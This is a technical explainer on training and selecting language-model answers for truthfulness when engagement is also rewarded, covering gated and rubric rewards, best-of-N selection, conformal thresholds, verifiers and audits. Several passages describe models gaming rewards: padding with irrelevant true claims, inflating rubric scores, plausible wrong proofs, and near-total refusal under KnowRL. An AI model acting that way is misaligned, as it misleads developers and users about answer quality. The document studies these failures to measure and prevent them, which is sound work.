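| Reward terms | λ | μ | Precision | Supported claims per answer | Win rate |
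|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original generator) | – | – | 45.0% | 23.5 | 50.0% |
| Precision | 0 | 0 | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail | 0.01 | 0 | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance | 0 | 0.1 | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |
| All three | 0.01 | 0.1 | 67.1% | 32.8 | 51.8% |
| All three, more weight on detail | 0.1 | 0.1 | 67.0% | 44.2 | 45.7% |

Adding the detail term alone gave the highest precision and the lowest win rate. The generator had learned to include general statements that were true but had little to do with the question. In an early experiment, when asked who Leon Wildes was, a model identified him as an immigration attorney and then listed many correct facts about immigration law, an answer that would have passed a filter that checked only for truth.

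The relevance term largely fixed this. Compared with training for precision alone, it raised the win rate by 10.9 percentage points and lowered precision by 1.6. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* reports this setting, which has no separate detail term, as its main result. Increasing λ from 0 to 0.1 while keeping the relevance term added about 15 supported claims and about 6 unsupported ones per answer, and the win rate fell below 50% again.

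Even with λ at zero, the first term favours longer answers. An answer with a single, supported claim earns 1/2, and one with ten claims, all supported, earns 10/11, or 0.91. An answer with 47 supported claims and three unsupported ones earns slightly more, 47/51, or 0.92. But in practice, training for precision alone reduced the number of claims per answer from about 46 to 40, because unsupported claims fell by more than supported ones rose.

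The relevance term resembles an engagement score because it measures a preference, though the preference is a language model's. Unlike predicted engagement, it is usually capped: once an answer beats the original generator's, making it more appealing adds no reward, and the whole term adds at most about as much reward as ten points of precision. The small loss of precision is encouraging, but it may not carry over to an engagement score that keeps rising as answers become more sensational.

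All these measurements come from automatic judges. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* used different models for training and evaluation, which reduces the risk that the generator merely learned one model's quirks, but no people checked the answers.

### A reproduction with a tenth of the training

Amatya, Setty and colleagues reported in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (October 2026) that none of five methods for improving factuality fully reproduced its published results. One of these, which they call FACTGRPO, is the method from *Learning to Reason for Factuality*. To test it, they used the original generator, reward formula and learning rate, and nearly all of the original prompts.

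However, they trained for 400 steps, compared with about 3,700 in the original, and used LoRA, which trains only a small set of added weights, where the original updated the whole model. Their first run left out the relevance term, but a second run that included it gave similar results.

| | Published change in precision | Change in the reproduction |
|---|---|---|
| Biographies | +21.2 points | +1.1 points |
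| Factual questions from AlpacaFarm | +19.5 points | +2.8 points |

The number of supported claims fell slightly in the reproduction, whereas it had risen in the original. The average reward rose only from 0.704 in the first 80 steps to 0.718 in the last 80, so the generator had hardly begun to learn from the reward. Amatya and colleagues acknowledge that their run used a tenth of the training budget and so did not fully test the method. Their result justifies a full independent run, but it is weak evidence against the published gains.

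Their version's accuracy also fell from 41.6% to 23.1% on TruthfulQA, a set of short questions that invite common misconceptions. But it had already fallen to 23.6% after the supervised stage, in which the generator learned from example answers before any reward was used. The drop therefore suggests a problem with the examples or the answer format, and is little evidence about the reward's effect.

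Their analysis of the reward formula doesn't depend on how long they trained. A supported claim raises the precision term whether or not it answers the question, and the relevance term was too small to offset this. They found that answers with more irrelevant claims earned higher rewards. But only 36% of this generator's biographies contained such claims, at the low end of the range for the methods that wrote long answers. The formula can reward padding, but this short run doesn't show that training increased it.

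The verifier also marks true claims as unsupported when its searches find no evidence for them. In Amatya and colleagues' study, two of the researchers checked 300 claims by hand. Where the two agreed, the verifier was correct on 97% of the claims it accepted but only 65% of those it rejected. A generator trained on these labels would learn to avoid some true statements, probably most often about obscure subjects.

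### When easy criteria make up for a critical one

A rubric is a checklist that a language model applies to an answer, and a rubric reward is usually a weighted sum of the criteria that the answer meets. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) examined the effects of training on such a sum. Its main experiments concern medical advice and use two measures, neither of which is truthfulness. Coverage is whether an answer meets criteria written for each case. Appropriateness is whether it meets separate criteria, written by physicians and held out from training, about getting the decision right for the user.

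Training Qwen3-4B on the weighted sum raised coverage from 26.6 to 32.1, but appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0. Given the prompt "My baby has a fever", the trained model wrote about 10,900 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria, one of which required that the referral to a doctor not be buried in long text.

This is probably because each criterion adds a fixed amount to the reward, however hard it is to meet. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* measured the effect of editing the untrained model's answers to 300 cases. Mentioning a relevant item without analysing it raised the reward by 7.3 points on average, while deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9. A reward made of a few truth criteria and many engagement criteria would have the same weakness.

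One remedy is to group related criteria and count a group only if the answer meets all of them. Suppose a group has three criteria, which the generator meets independently with probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1. If the reward is the fraction of criteria met, raising any of these probabilities by 0.1 adds 0.033 to the expected reward. With grouping, the expected reward is the probability of meeting all three, which starts at 0.081. Raising the 0.1 to 0.2 adds 0.081, but raising a 0.9 to 1 adds only 0.009, so training concentrates on the criterion that the generator usually fails.

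The paper's method, ProRubric, also rewrites each group as a single description and adds a veto, which is a condition, such as delaying urgent care, that voids the group whatever else the answer contains. The table compares several rewards, and each trained result is an average over three runs.

| Reward | Coverage | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Weighted sum | 32.1 | 26.0 |
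| Weighted sum, half the length limit | 30.4 | 27.1 |
| Same criteria in all-or-nothing groups | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| Same criteria, one overall score from the judge | 34.9 | 36.7 |
| ProRubric | 35.0 | 36.8 |
| ProRubric without vetoes | 34.9 | 34.5 |
| ProRubric with partial credit for groups | 35.1 | 36.3 |

Changing only how the judge combined the separate criteria recovered 9 to 11 points of appropriateness, while shorter answers alone recovered almost nothing. This is good evidence that adding up the criteria caused part of the damage. It is weak evidence for strict gates in particular, because partial credit and a single overall score did about as well as all-or-nothing groups.

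Every trained version remained well below the untrained model on appropriateness. ProRubric still adds the scores of its groups, so a generator can offset a low score in one group with a high score in another. Training on the weighted sum lowered appropriateness less in science and dialogue than in medicine, and raised it on writing tasks.

### Vetoes and essential criteria

A veto is most useful against faults that no criterion mentions. In the editing test, recommending an unnecessary high-risk test raised the weighted sum by 0.3 points but lowered ProRubric's reward by 5.8. Vetoes had a less clear effect on the trained model. Removing them lowered appropriateness by 2.3 points, less than the 2.7-point variation across ProRubric's training runs.

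Yu and colleagues use a stronger version that can void the whole reward. Their rubrics label each criterion as essential or additional. The reward is a weighted sum of all the criteria, but it becomes zero in any of three cases:

- The answer scores below 0.5 on an essential criterion.
- It scores at least 0.5 but less than 1 on two or more essential criteria.
- It breaks a basic rule, for example by repeating itself endlessly or mixing languages.

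For a truthfulness chain, a developer could make the accuracy of the main claims an essential criterion and engagement an additional one, so an engaging falsehood would earn no reward if the verifier recognised it as false. With three sets of training data, Yu and colleagues' system scored 0.8 to 1.7 points higher on average across 15 visual benchmarks than one trained only on whether the final answer was correct. But their system also had more detailed criteria and a different way of scoring them, so the comparison doesn't show how much the essential criteria contributed.

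### A gate for correct proofs

*H²R* (Tu, Li and Wen, 2026) tested a gated reward against softer versions in mathematics. The gate checks whether a proof is correct, and the secondary score p, from 1 to 5, rates the quality of the reasoning. A wrong proof earns 0, and a correct one earns

0.6 + 0.4 × min(1, p / 4).

This has the same form as the gated reward for the lively and careful generators, with reasoning quality in place of engagement. A language model judges both properties by comparing the proof with a human-written solution.

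| Reward | Test problems solved | Wrong answers with a quality score of 3 or more |
|---|---|---|
| No gate (weighted sum) | 39.1% | 34.2% |
| Soft gate (some reward for wrong answers) | 41.3% | 18.7% |
| Hard gate | 45.7% | 0.0% |

The hard gate's lead over the soft one is two problems on a test set of only 46. The three training runs with the hard gate solved 20, 21 and 22 problems, a spread as large as that lead. The results favour the hard gate, but they come from one model, and a difference this small could easily be chance.

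Tu and colleagues treat the last column as the rate of reward hacking, in which the model earns reward without doing what the developer wants. The 0.0%, which would be impressive if it meant that wrong proofs no longer looked convincing, conflicts with the average quality score of 3.89 they report for the hard gate. If 45.7% of answers were correct and scored the maximum of 5, and every wrong answer scored at most 2, the average could be no higher than 3.37.

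The two figures may come from different sets of answers, or the 0.0% may reflect the rule that wrong answers earn nothing. In either case, the 0.0% is poor evidence that training removed plausible but wrong proofs. A truthfulness experiment would need separate figures for how often the judge scores false answers highly and how often those answers earn a reward.

### Small differences that train as strongly as falsehood

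The balance between truth and engagement also depends on how the training method rescales rewards. Many versions of GRPO, including the one that Yu and colleagues use, subtract the group's average reward from each reward and divide by the group's standard deviation. The result determines how strongly the update favours or disfavours each answer.

Consider two groups of four answers under the gated reward T × (0.6 + 0.4E).

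| Group | Rewards | After rescaling |
|---|---|---|
| One true answer, three false | 0.8, 0, 0, 0 | +1.73, −0.58, −0.58, −0.58 |
| Four true answers, one slightly more engaging | 0.808, 0.8, 0.8, 0.8 | +1.73, −0.58, −0.58, −0.58 |

In the second group, the answers differ by only 0.02 in engagement, but the update is as strong as the one that separates true answers from false ones. As training makes more drafts pass the filter, more groups resemble the second, and engagement determines a growing share of what the generator learns. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* subtracts the average but does not divide by the standard deviation. Under that rule, the best answer's lead over the average is 0.6 in the first group and 0.006 in the second.

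The opposite problem arises when a useful score varies too little to affect the total. Yu and colleagues give the example of a text-recognition score that stays above 0.9 whether there is one mistake or ten. They therefore stretch each criterion's scores within a group before adding them. The stretched scores run from 0.5 to 1 if every answer in the group scores above a threshold, and from 0 to 1 if some score above it and some below. With a threshold of 0.5, raw scores of 0.90, 0.95 and 0.99 become 0.50, 0.78 and 1.

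Stretching keeps a score with a narrow range from having too little effect on the sum, but it also changes which answers pass the gate, because Yu and colleagues apply their rules on essential criteria to the stretched scores. An answer with raw scores of 0.95 on two essential criteria would earn zero if the scores in its group ran from 0.90 to 0.99 on both, because stretching would lower each 0.95 to 0.78, which counts as only partly meeting a criterion. The same answer would earn full credit if every answer in its group scored 0.95. A developer who wants a fixed standard of truth would have to apply the gate to the raw truthfulness score and stretch only the engagement score.

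### When the gate almost never opens

The main objection to a gated reward is that it can leave the generator with nothing to learn from. If every answer in a group fails, all the rewards are zero, no answer is above average, and the generator doesn't change. If only 2% of drafts pass, as in the earlier example of a popular misconception, this happens to 92% of groups of four, even though the generator most needs correcting on such questions.

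Requiring several criteria at once makes this worse. If the generator meets each of three criteria with probability 0.1, it meets all three once in a thousand answers, and doubling one of the probabilities adds 0.001 to the expected reward. When *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* merged all of a rubric's groups into one, every answer got the same reward in about two thirds of the groups of sampled answers. The merged version matched ProRubric on appropriateness but had lower coverage, 33.5 against 35.0.

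A developer could reward partial success, but it matters which property earns the partial credit. The soft gate in *H²R* rewarded good-looking reasoning in wrong proofs, and did worse than the hard gate in that small test. The partial credit in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* went to answers that met some of the criteria in a group, and did no harm. For a truthfulness chain, this suggests rewarding an answer for the share of its claims that are true, but withholding the engagement reward until it passes the gate. An answer with eight true claims out of ten would then earn more than one with four, but neither would earn the engagement reward.

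Another remedy is to give the model hints during training. Tu and colleagues used problems in three parts, with the first two leading up to a final proof. The model saw solutions to the first two parts, which made it more likely to write a correct proof that the gate would accept. They removed the hints for testing. After training with hints written by another model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct solved 34.8% of the test problems, compared with 19.6% after training without hints. Hints taken from unrelated problems raised the figure only to 21.7%, so the content of the hints mattered.

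A developer training for truthfulness could similarly show the generator a reliable source during training and remove it later. The generator might learn to answer correctly, but it might also learn to state facts confidently when it no longer has the source it needs to know them. The mathematics experiment can't show which would happen, because a model can work out a proof by reasoning, which it can't do for an obscure date.

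A third option is to reward the generator for declining to answer, which gives it an alternative to repeating a falsehood. The size of that reward is critical. KnowRL, another method that Amatya and colleagues tested, gives 2 points for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 1 for a refusal. If the generator is right with probability p, answering earns 2p − (1 − p), or 3p − 1, on average. Refusing therefore earns more whenever p is below two thirds, which includes questions the generator would get right half the time.

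In four of Amatya and colleagues' five training runs with this method, the model ended up refusing at least 96% of questions. The fifth run followed the published procedure, with supervised examples first and a low learning rate, and refused only 0.2%. However, on 500 questions from SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, the model that KnowRL's developers released declined 93%, up from 10% before training, and answered two correctly, down from nine. Its reported accuracy still rose from 2.0% to 5.7%, because that measure counts only the questions it answered.

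### Choosing training examples with a chain

A developer can also run a chain once, before training, to choose examples. The gate's mistakes then enter the training data, but the generator can't keep finding new ones, as it would if the chain supplied the reward during training.

*Learning to Reason for Factuality* did this in two ways. In the first, it drew ten answers to each of about 3,000 prompts and trained the generator to imitate the answer to each prompt with the highest factual precision. Precision rose by 10.9 percentage points, but the average number of supported claims fell from 23.5 to 17.5. This is best-of-N selection using only a truthfulness score, which usually favors answers that say less.

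The second used a chain with filters to build pairs of better and worse answers:

1. Draw ten answers to a prompt and measure the factual precision of each.
2. Consider every pair of answers, and discard pairs whose precision differs by no more than 10 percentage points.
3. Discard pairs whose lengths differ by more than 10%.
4. Keep the remaining pair with the largest difference in precision, or drop the prompt if no pair remains.
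5. Train the generator to favour the more precise answer in each pair.

This chain filters partly for length and ranks by truthfulness, the reverse of filtering for truthfulness and then ranking by engagement. The length filter is meant to keep the generator from learning to write shorter answers instead of more accurate ones. The chain produced about 3,700 pairs. Training on these pairs started from the generator that had learned to imitate the most precise answers, and it raised precision to 67.8% and supported claims to 25.7.

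However, the new answers won only 37.8% of comparisons with the original generator's, while answers from training on the live reward for precision and relevance won 54.4%. No step in the chain checked whether an answer was relevant or helpful. A filter on a third property, such as requiring the preferred answer to beat the original generator's, might have prevented some of that loss, though it would have left fewer pairs to train on.

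## Limiting and testing the second selection

Training can make a generator write fewer falsehoods, but a system that ranks drafts by engagement may still select drafts that contain the remaining ones. A developer can weaken that ranking, check the selected answer again, or have the system send nothing.

| Safeguard | Error it addresses | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Draw fewer drafts | Rare falsehoods that only a large search finds | Less engaging answers, and more questions on which no draft passes |
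| Choose partly at random | A false draft winning because of its score | Less engaging answers, and more false ones if the ranking favoured true drafts |
| Cap the engagement score | Falsehoods with extreme scores | Real differences above the cap no longer count |
| Verify the selected answer again | Falsehoods that the gate accepted | Extra computation, and more rejected true answers |
| Send nothing if no draft passes | Sending the best of a bad set | Unanswered questions |

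Fewer drafts, random choice and caps change only which accepted draft the system sends. They rarely help on a question where every accepted draft is false.

### Fewer drafts and capped scores

In the earlier worked example, drawing 8 drafts instead of 300 cuts the share of false answers from 46.5% to 7.8%, but it also cuts the chance of finding an accepted draft with an engagement score above 0.95 from 98% to 10%. On the hard questions described earlier, where only 2% of drafts are true, the gate rejects all 8 drafts 37% of the time. This is a limited loss, because most drafts that pass on those questions are false.

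Capping the engagement score lets the developer keep generating many drafts. In the example where accepted true drafts had an average engagement score of 0.5 and accepted false ones 0.4, but the false ones' scores varied twice as much, a system that generates 1,000 drafts and sends the highest-scoring accepted one sends a falsehood about 46% of the time. If the system treats every score above 0.6 as 0.6 and picks at random among the tied drafts, it sends a falsehood 4.3% of the time, however many drafts it generates beyond the first few dozen. The cap lowers the median engagement score of its answers from about 0.84 to 0.64.

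A cap of 0.8 would barely help, because 43% of accepted drafts above that score are false. The developer needs truth labels to choose the cap, because the engagement scores alone don't show where false drafts start being selected.

### Finding the point where more search does harm

HedgeTune, a method from Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, uses labelled drafts to decide how strongly to select. It needs two scores for each draft: the proxy that the system will rank by, and a "true" reward from a more reliable source, such as a stronger but slower model. For best-of-N, it works like this:

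1. Convert each proxy score to a percentile u, between 0 and 1.
2. Use the labels to estimate the true reward r(u) at each percentile.
3. Average r(u) with weights n × u^(n − 1), which describe how likely the best of n drafts is to come from each percentile.
4. Find the n at which this average stops rising.

For step 4, HedgeTune looks for the n at which the integral of

r(u) × (1 + n × ln u) × u^(n − 1)

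from 0 to 1 equals zero. This integral is the derivative of the average with respect to n.

Suppose a developer sorts accepted drafts by engagement and finds that 80% of the bottom half are true, 98% of the next 45%, and 60% of the top 5%. If the true reward is whether a draft is true, the developer can use the same labels to estimate how often the most engaging draft will be true for any number of accepted drafts.

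| Accepted drafts compared | Selected drafts that are true |
|---|---|
| 1 | 87.1% |
| 2 | 89.8% |
| 3 | 90.3% |
| 4 | 89.8% |
| 8 | 85.1% |
| 30 | 68.2% |

HedgeTune would choose three. Nearly 10% of the answers would still be false, because the method adjusts the selection but doesn't remove false answers that passed the truthfulness filter. A developer who also cares about engagement would use a different true reward, such as the engagement of true answers minus a penalty for false ones.

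As n grows, the average can change direction more than once, although Khalaf and colleagues state a theorem that it does so at most once for any bounded, non-negative true reward. If the top 0.01% of drafts in the example were all true, the share of true answers would rise to 90.3%, fall to about 61% with 100 drafts, and then climb to nearly 100% with 100,000. The theorem does hold if r(u) itself changes direction at most once. A developer can avoid relying on it by calculating the whole curve instead of searching for one turning point.

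HedgeTune can also tune soft best-of-N, which picks a draft at random with probability proportional to e^(λ × score). At λ = 0 every draft has an equal chance, and as λ grows the rule approaches plain best-of-N. At the best λ, the true reward of the selected drafts no longer correlates with their percentile on the proxy. A third version, best-of-Poisson, draws a random number of drafts, and the developer tunes only the average number.

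Khalaf and colleagues first tested the method on 60,000 responses to one prompt, using a proxy they had made misleading only at the top of its range. With the top 5% misleading, tuned soft best-of-N achieved about 10% more true reward than plain best-of-N once n reached about 50. They then trained small reward models on the preferences of a larger one and used them to rank 12,600 responses to each of 800 prompts. Tuning found the peak in cases where the true reward rose and then fell. When selecting by the proxy always lowered the true reward, the best λ was zero, which means ignoring the proxy.

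These tests had no gate and did not measure truthfulness. Tuning also sets one n or λ for all prompts, so the value can be too high for questions that attract engaging myths and too low for others.

### Pessimistic selection

In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) propose a rule whose worst-case guarantee does not weaken as the number of drafts grows. The rule weights drafts by the same formula as constrained pessimistic sampling, in which a larger β makes the choice more random. The system goes through the drafts in turn, accepts each with a probability proportional to its weight, and sends the first one it accepts. The paper calls the rule pessimistic because it treats a very high score on a rare draft as a possible mistake.

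The guarantee compares the rule with some better way of choosing answers. Let ε² be the reward model's mean squared error on the generator's ordinary drafts. Let C be the coverage coefficient of the better way, which is large if it relies on answers that the generator rarely writes. The expected true reward then falls short by at most a constant times

√(C × ε²) + β × C + ε² / β.

This bound doesn't depend on N, provided N is large enough for the chosen β. The corresponding bound for plain best-of-N includes √(N × ε²), which grows with every extra draft, and Huang and colleagues construct cases where the true reward does fall this way. Even with the best N for each problem, reducing a reward model's error ε by a factor of 1,000 lowers the best possible bound by a factor of about 1,000 for pessimistic selection but only about 100 for plain best-of-N.

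The bound needs rewards within a fixed range, a small average error on the generator's drafts, and a generator that writes good answers often enough for C to be moderate. The best β depends on C and ε, which developers usually don't know, so they have to tune β.

Huang and colleagues tested both rules with 8,192 drafts per question. The table shows the relative change in accuracy, compared with a single draft, when Phi-3-Mini, a small open model, answered school mathematics questions.

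| Reward model | Parameters | Plain best-of-N | Pessimistic selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| OASST | 1.4 billion | −5.6% | +0.9% |
| Gemma-RM | 2 billion | +4.1% | +5.6% |
| Llama-RM | 3 billion | +12.1% | +12.0% |
| ArmoRM | 7 billion | +13.1% | +12.4% |

Pessimistic selection clearly helped only with the smallest reward model, where plain selection did harm. The other differences are within or close to the margins of error. All of these results are for the best β the researchers tried. They suspect that the gap is small because the answers were either right or wrong, and their theory predicts that a well-tuned best-of-N does nearly as well in that case.

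In a truthfulness chain, the reward in this theorem would be engagement. If a false answer passes the gate and people actually find it engaging, sending it counts as a success. Coverage control would limit how often that happens, but neither method makes the gate more accurate.

### What "almost surely safe" guarantees

Some methods offer a stronger guarantee than a limit on average reward. *Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time* (Ji, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that gives each response a safety budget. As the generator writes, a learned cost model assigns each piece of text a cost of zero or more, which the system subtracts from the remaining budget. Since costs can't be negative, harmless text can't offset earlier harm. A response that uses up the budget receives an infinite penalty.

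They prove that if some way of generating text has a finite expected cost under this penalty, the best one stays within the budget with probability 1. This is stricter than the limits on averages described earlier. But only harms that the cost model detects count toward the budget. If the model assigns no cost to a dangerous instruction, a response containing it can still count as "almost surely safe" under the theorem.

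The working system, InferenceGuard, approximates the theory by generating several continuations at a time, keeping the most promising ones, and using a large finite penalty. With a budget of 10, the share of responses within the limit was 91.04% for Alpaca-7B, which had no safety training, and 100% for Beaver-7B-v3, which did. Ji and colleagues measured these rates with the same kind of cost model that guided the search, so the 100% is not an independent measurement of safety. The 9% of Alpaca's responses that went over budget also show that a limited search can fail to achieve the theorem's guarantee.

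An ordinary truthfulness gate already gives a guarantee of this kind, since every answer it lets through has a truth score of at least b. It is uncertain how often answers with such scores are false.

### Thresholds calibrated on labelled answers

Labelled answers can connect the threshold to actual errors. Conformal risk control, a standard statistical method, does this without assuming that the verifier's scores are accurate probabilities. Given n labelled answers and a target α, the developer picks the loosest threshold for which

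(number of labelled answers that are accepted and false + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α.

With 499 labelled answers and a target of 2%, at most nine can be both accepted and false. The guarantee requires future answers to come from the same process as the labelled ones. *SCP-NL2TL* (2026), which applies the method to translations into formal logic, notes that the target cannot be below 1/(n + 1). With 499 answers, that minimum is 0.2%.

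The target covers all answers, including those the gate rejects. If the gate accepts only 20% of answers, a 2% target allows up to one in ten accepted answers to be false. *Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering* (2026) notes that ordinary thresholds for abstaining don't generally control the error rate among accepted answers either, although newer methods aim to control it directly.

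Strict targets can also leave many questions unanswered. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) tested a calibrated threshold with a 10% target on science questions. The threshold lowered the measured risk of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, from 22.3% to 5.4%, but the system answered only 29% of the questions. Llama-3.1-8B reached a risk of 6.7% while answering 70%.

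Ranking by engagement can break such a guarantee. In the example with 300 drafts, any one draft has a 3% chance of being both accepted and false, so a threshold calibrated to 3% would be valid if the system drew only one draft. But with the same threshold, the most engaging accepted draft out of 300 is false 46.5% of the time. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) describes the general problem that a guarantee that holds on average may fail for the cases a data-dependent rule selects.

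Statisticians have developed guarantees that hold for selected cases. *Confidence on the Focal* (2024) constructs them for whichever cases a selection rule picks, and *Valid Selection among Conformal Sets* (2025) shows how much stricter the initial error level must be when a system chooses among several calibrated sets. For a truthfulness chain, the most direct approach is to calibrate on the answers the whole chain selects.

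Conformal risk control assumes that a stricter threshold never increases the error, but in a chain it can. A stricter truthfulness threshold may remove a true draft that had the highest engagement score, so that a false draft is chosen instead. *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling* (2026) calibrates a threshold on factuality labels and handles non-monotone risk by replacing the estimated risk curve with a monotone envelope. Its guarantee covers answers from its own random sampler, so a developer who ranked several of those answers by engagement would need to calibrate again.

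*Conformal Arbitrage* (2025) calibrates both steps of a selection together. A "Primary" model shortlists the options that it scores nearly as high as its top one, and a "Guardian" model picks the safest of them. The method uses labelled contexts to set how wide the shortlist must be to keep risk within a budget. Applied to truthfulness, it would shortlist outputs by engagement and then choose among them by truthfulness. But the calibration measures risk with the Guardian's own score, so it doesn't count falsehoods that the Guardian misses.

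### Checking the selected answer again

A second verifier can give the system new information about whether a particular answer is true, which none of these methods does. If it checks only the selected draft, the developer can use a much slower verifier than would be practical for 300 drafts.

Suppose 46.5% of the answers selected from 300 drafts are false, and a second verifier accepts 95% of true answers and 10% of false ones. The false share falls to 8.4%, but the system rejects about 45% of its selected answers. With eight drafts, the same check lowers the false share from 7.8% to 0.9% and rejects about 12%. If the second verifier shares many of the gate's mistakes and accepts 60% of false answers, the false share with 300 drafts falls only to 35%. The second verifier should therefore work differently from the gate, for example by consulting other sources, and the developer should measure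 its error rates on selected answers.

After a rejection, the system can decline to answer or try the next most engaging draft. Trying repeatedly has the same drawback as sampling drafts until one passes. To avoid that, the system can stop after one or two attempts and reply, "I couldn't verify an answer."

### Combining verifiers without labels

Several weak verifiers together can make a better check than any one of them, but a developer may not know which to trust. In *FUSE*, Lee, Ma and colleagues (2026) estimate this without labels by looking at how often the verifiers agree.

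Code each verdict as +1 or −1, and suppose that half the answers are correct. Suppose also that, once we know whether an answer is correct, the verifiers' errors are independent. Verifiers 1 and 2 then agree more than chance only because both respond to correctness, and their covariance is

(2a₁ − 1) × (2a₂ − 1),

where each a is a verifier's accuracy, averaged over correct and wrong answers. If three verifiers have covariances of 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24, with verifier 1 in the two larger pairs, then (2a₁ − 1)² = 0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64, so verifier 1 is 90% accurate. The other two come out at 80% and 70%.

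FUSE first converts the verifiers' raw scores to verdicts, using thresholds that make their errors look as independent as possible. It uses the verifiers' estimated accuracies to calculate how likely each answer is to be correct, then trains a final scoring rule on those estimates. More than half of the verifiers must be better than chance.

Lee and colleagues tested selection for correctness on academic questions. Choosing among 100 answers from Llama 3.3 70B to the difficult science questions of GPQA Diamond, FUSE was right 64.4% of the time, compared with 57.6% for the verifiers' average score and 42.3% for a random choice. On a 649-question subset of Humanity's Last Exam, FUSE was right 54.3% of the time, only slightly more often than a random choice (52.1%) or the average score (51.4%), even though Lee and colleagues had excluded questions with no correct answer among the candidates.

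FUSE could fail on popular misconceptions. If most of the verifiers rate as true the claim that people use only ten per cent of their brains, their agreement will lead FUSE to treat a verifier that rates it false as unreliable. FUSE also requires running many verifiers, up to 33 in the tests with Llama, which Lee and colleagues consider its main limitation.

### Sending uncertain answers to a stronger check

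A system can also reserve its best verifier for answers that a faster one scores inconclusively. OMVV, described in *Online Verification of Language Model Responses Under Cost Constraints* (Hajihashemi and Shen, 2026), sets two thresholds for the faster verifier's score. It accepts answers that score above the upper threshold, rejects those below the lower one, and sends the rest to an "oracle", a slower verifier whose verdict it treats as correct.

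The oracle also checks a random sample of the answers that the weak verifier accepted or rejected. Without these audits, the system could not detect the falsehoods it confidently accepts. If the target is to accept at most 20% of wrong answers, each wrong answer above the upper threshold raises the threshold by 0.8 of a step, and each wrong answer below it lowers the threshold by 0.2. These adjustments balance when the system accepts one in five wrong answers. If the oracle audits only 10% of confident acceptances, each audited case counts ten times. OMVV also learns which of several weak verifiers to use as the questions change.

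Hajihashemi and Shen prove that the share of wrong answers accepted stays below the target plus a margin that shrinks with more data. The proof makes no assumption about the questions or the weak verifiers, but it relies on the oracle. On TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, OMVV accepted 19.9% of wrong answers with GPT-4o as the oracle, compared with 40.3% and 32.5% for two systems that each used a single weak verifier. It consulted GPT-4o on 16.5% of answers, and verification cost 28% as much as sending every answer to GPT-4o.

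A 20% false-acceptance rate is too high for many uses. OMVV also checks answers one at a time and doesn't rank the ones it accepts. In a truthfulness chain, its random audits should sample the answers the system selects, because sampling from all accepted answers would adjust the threshold mostly to answers users never see.

### Auditing the answers that the chain selects

A developer can measure the effect of ranking directly by running the chain at several search sizes on the same drafts:

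1. Sample prompts from those that users send, and generate a pool of 300 drafts for each.
2. Compute the gate score and engagement score of every draft once, and save them.
3. For each search size N, such as 1, 8, 30, 100 and 300, take the first N drafts in each pool and apply the gate.
4. If any drafts pass, record the one with the highest engagement score and another picked at random from those that passed. If none passes, record that the system declined to answer.
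5. Have an independent judge label both drafts for truth, without seeing the scores or knowing which draft won.

The random accepted drafts show how many falsehoods the gate lets through, and comparing them with the top-ranked drafts shows how many more ranking adds. The comparison has to use the same N for both, because as N grows, more hard questions have at least one accepted draft, so even the random drafts are false more often. Reusing a fixed pool of drafts for each question also reduces labelling, because the same draft often ranks first at several values of N. The judge should mark misleading omissions separately, since they can increase while the number of false statements stays at zero.

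Detecting a small effect takes many prompts. In the earlier example, ranking eight drafts raises the false share from 4.3% to 7.8%, and a developer would need roughly 700 prompts for an 80% chance of detecting that difference. With 300 drafts, the difference is large enough that a few dozen prompts would suffice. A developer who plans to use eight drafts can therefore test with many more drafts first, to find out with fewer prompts whether the engagement score favours falsehoods.

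The developer estimates an upper limit on the share of false answers by auditing selected answers to new prompts, one per prompt, at the N that the product will use. If a share q of selected answers is false, the chance of finding no falsehoods in 300 is (1 − q)^300. This chance is 5% when q is 0.99%, so finding none supports an upper limit of about 1% with 95% confidence. The limit rises to 1.6% with one falsehood and 2.6% with three. Supporting a limit of 0.1% would take about 3,000 answers with no falsehoods.

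Finding no falsehoods in a random sample of accepted drafts does not limit how often the drafts selected for engagement are false. Suppose one accepted draft in 1,000 is false, but false drafts always have the highest engagement score. An audit of 300 random accepted drafts would find no falsehoods 74% of the time. A system that ranks 300 accepted drafts per question would send a falsehood 26% of the time, and one that ranks 3,000 would send one 95% of the time.

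The calculation also requires independent answers. Ten answers to each of 30 questions provide less evidence than one answer to each of 300 questions, because a generator that gets a question wrong once will often get it wrong again. If all ten answers to a question are always true or false together, finding no falsehoods supports an upper limit no lower than 9.5%. The developer should also choose N before the final audit, or choose it with different prompts, because otherwise the best-looking setting may look best only by chance.

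The judge may also miss falsehoods. If it detects only 64% of those among the selected answers, an audit that finds none supports a limit of about 1.6% instead of 1%. A judge that relies on the same sources as the gate could miss nearly all of them, so people should check at least some of the answers against other sources. The developer needs a new audit after changing the generator, the gate, the engagement model or N, because any of these changes affects which answers the system selects.
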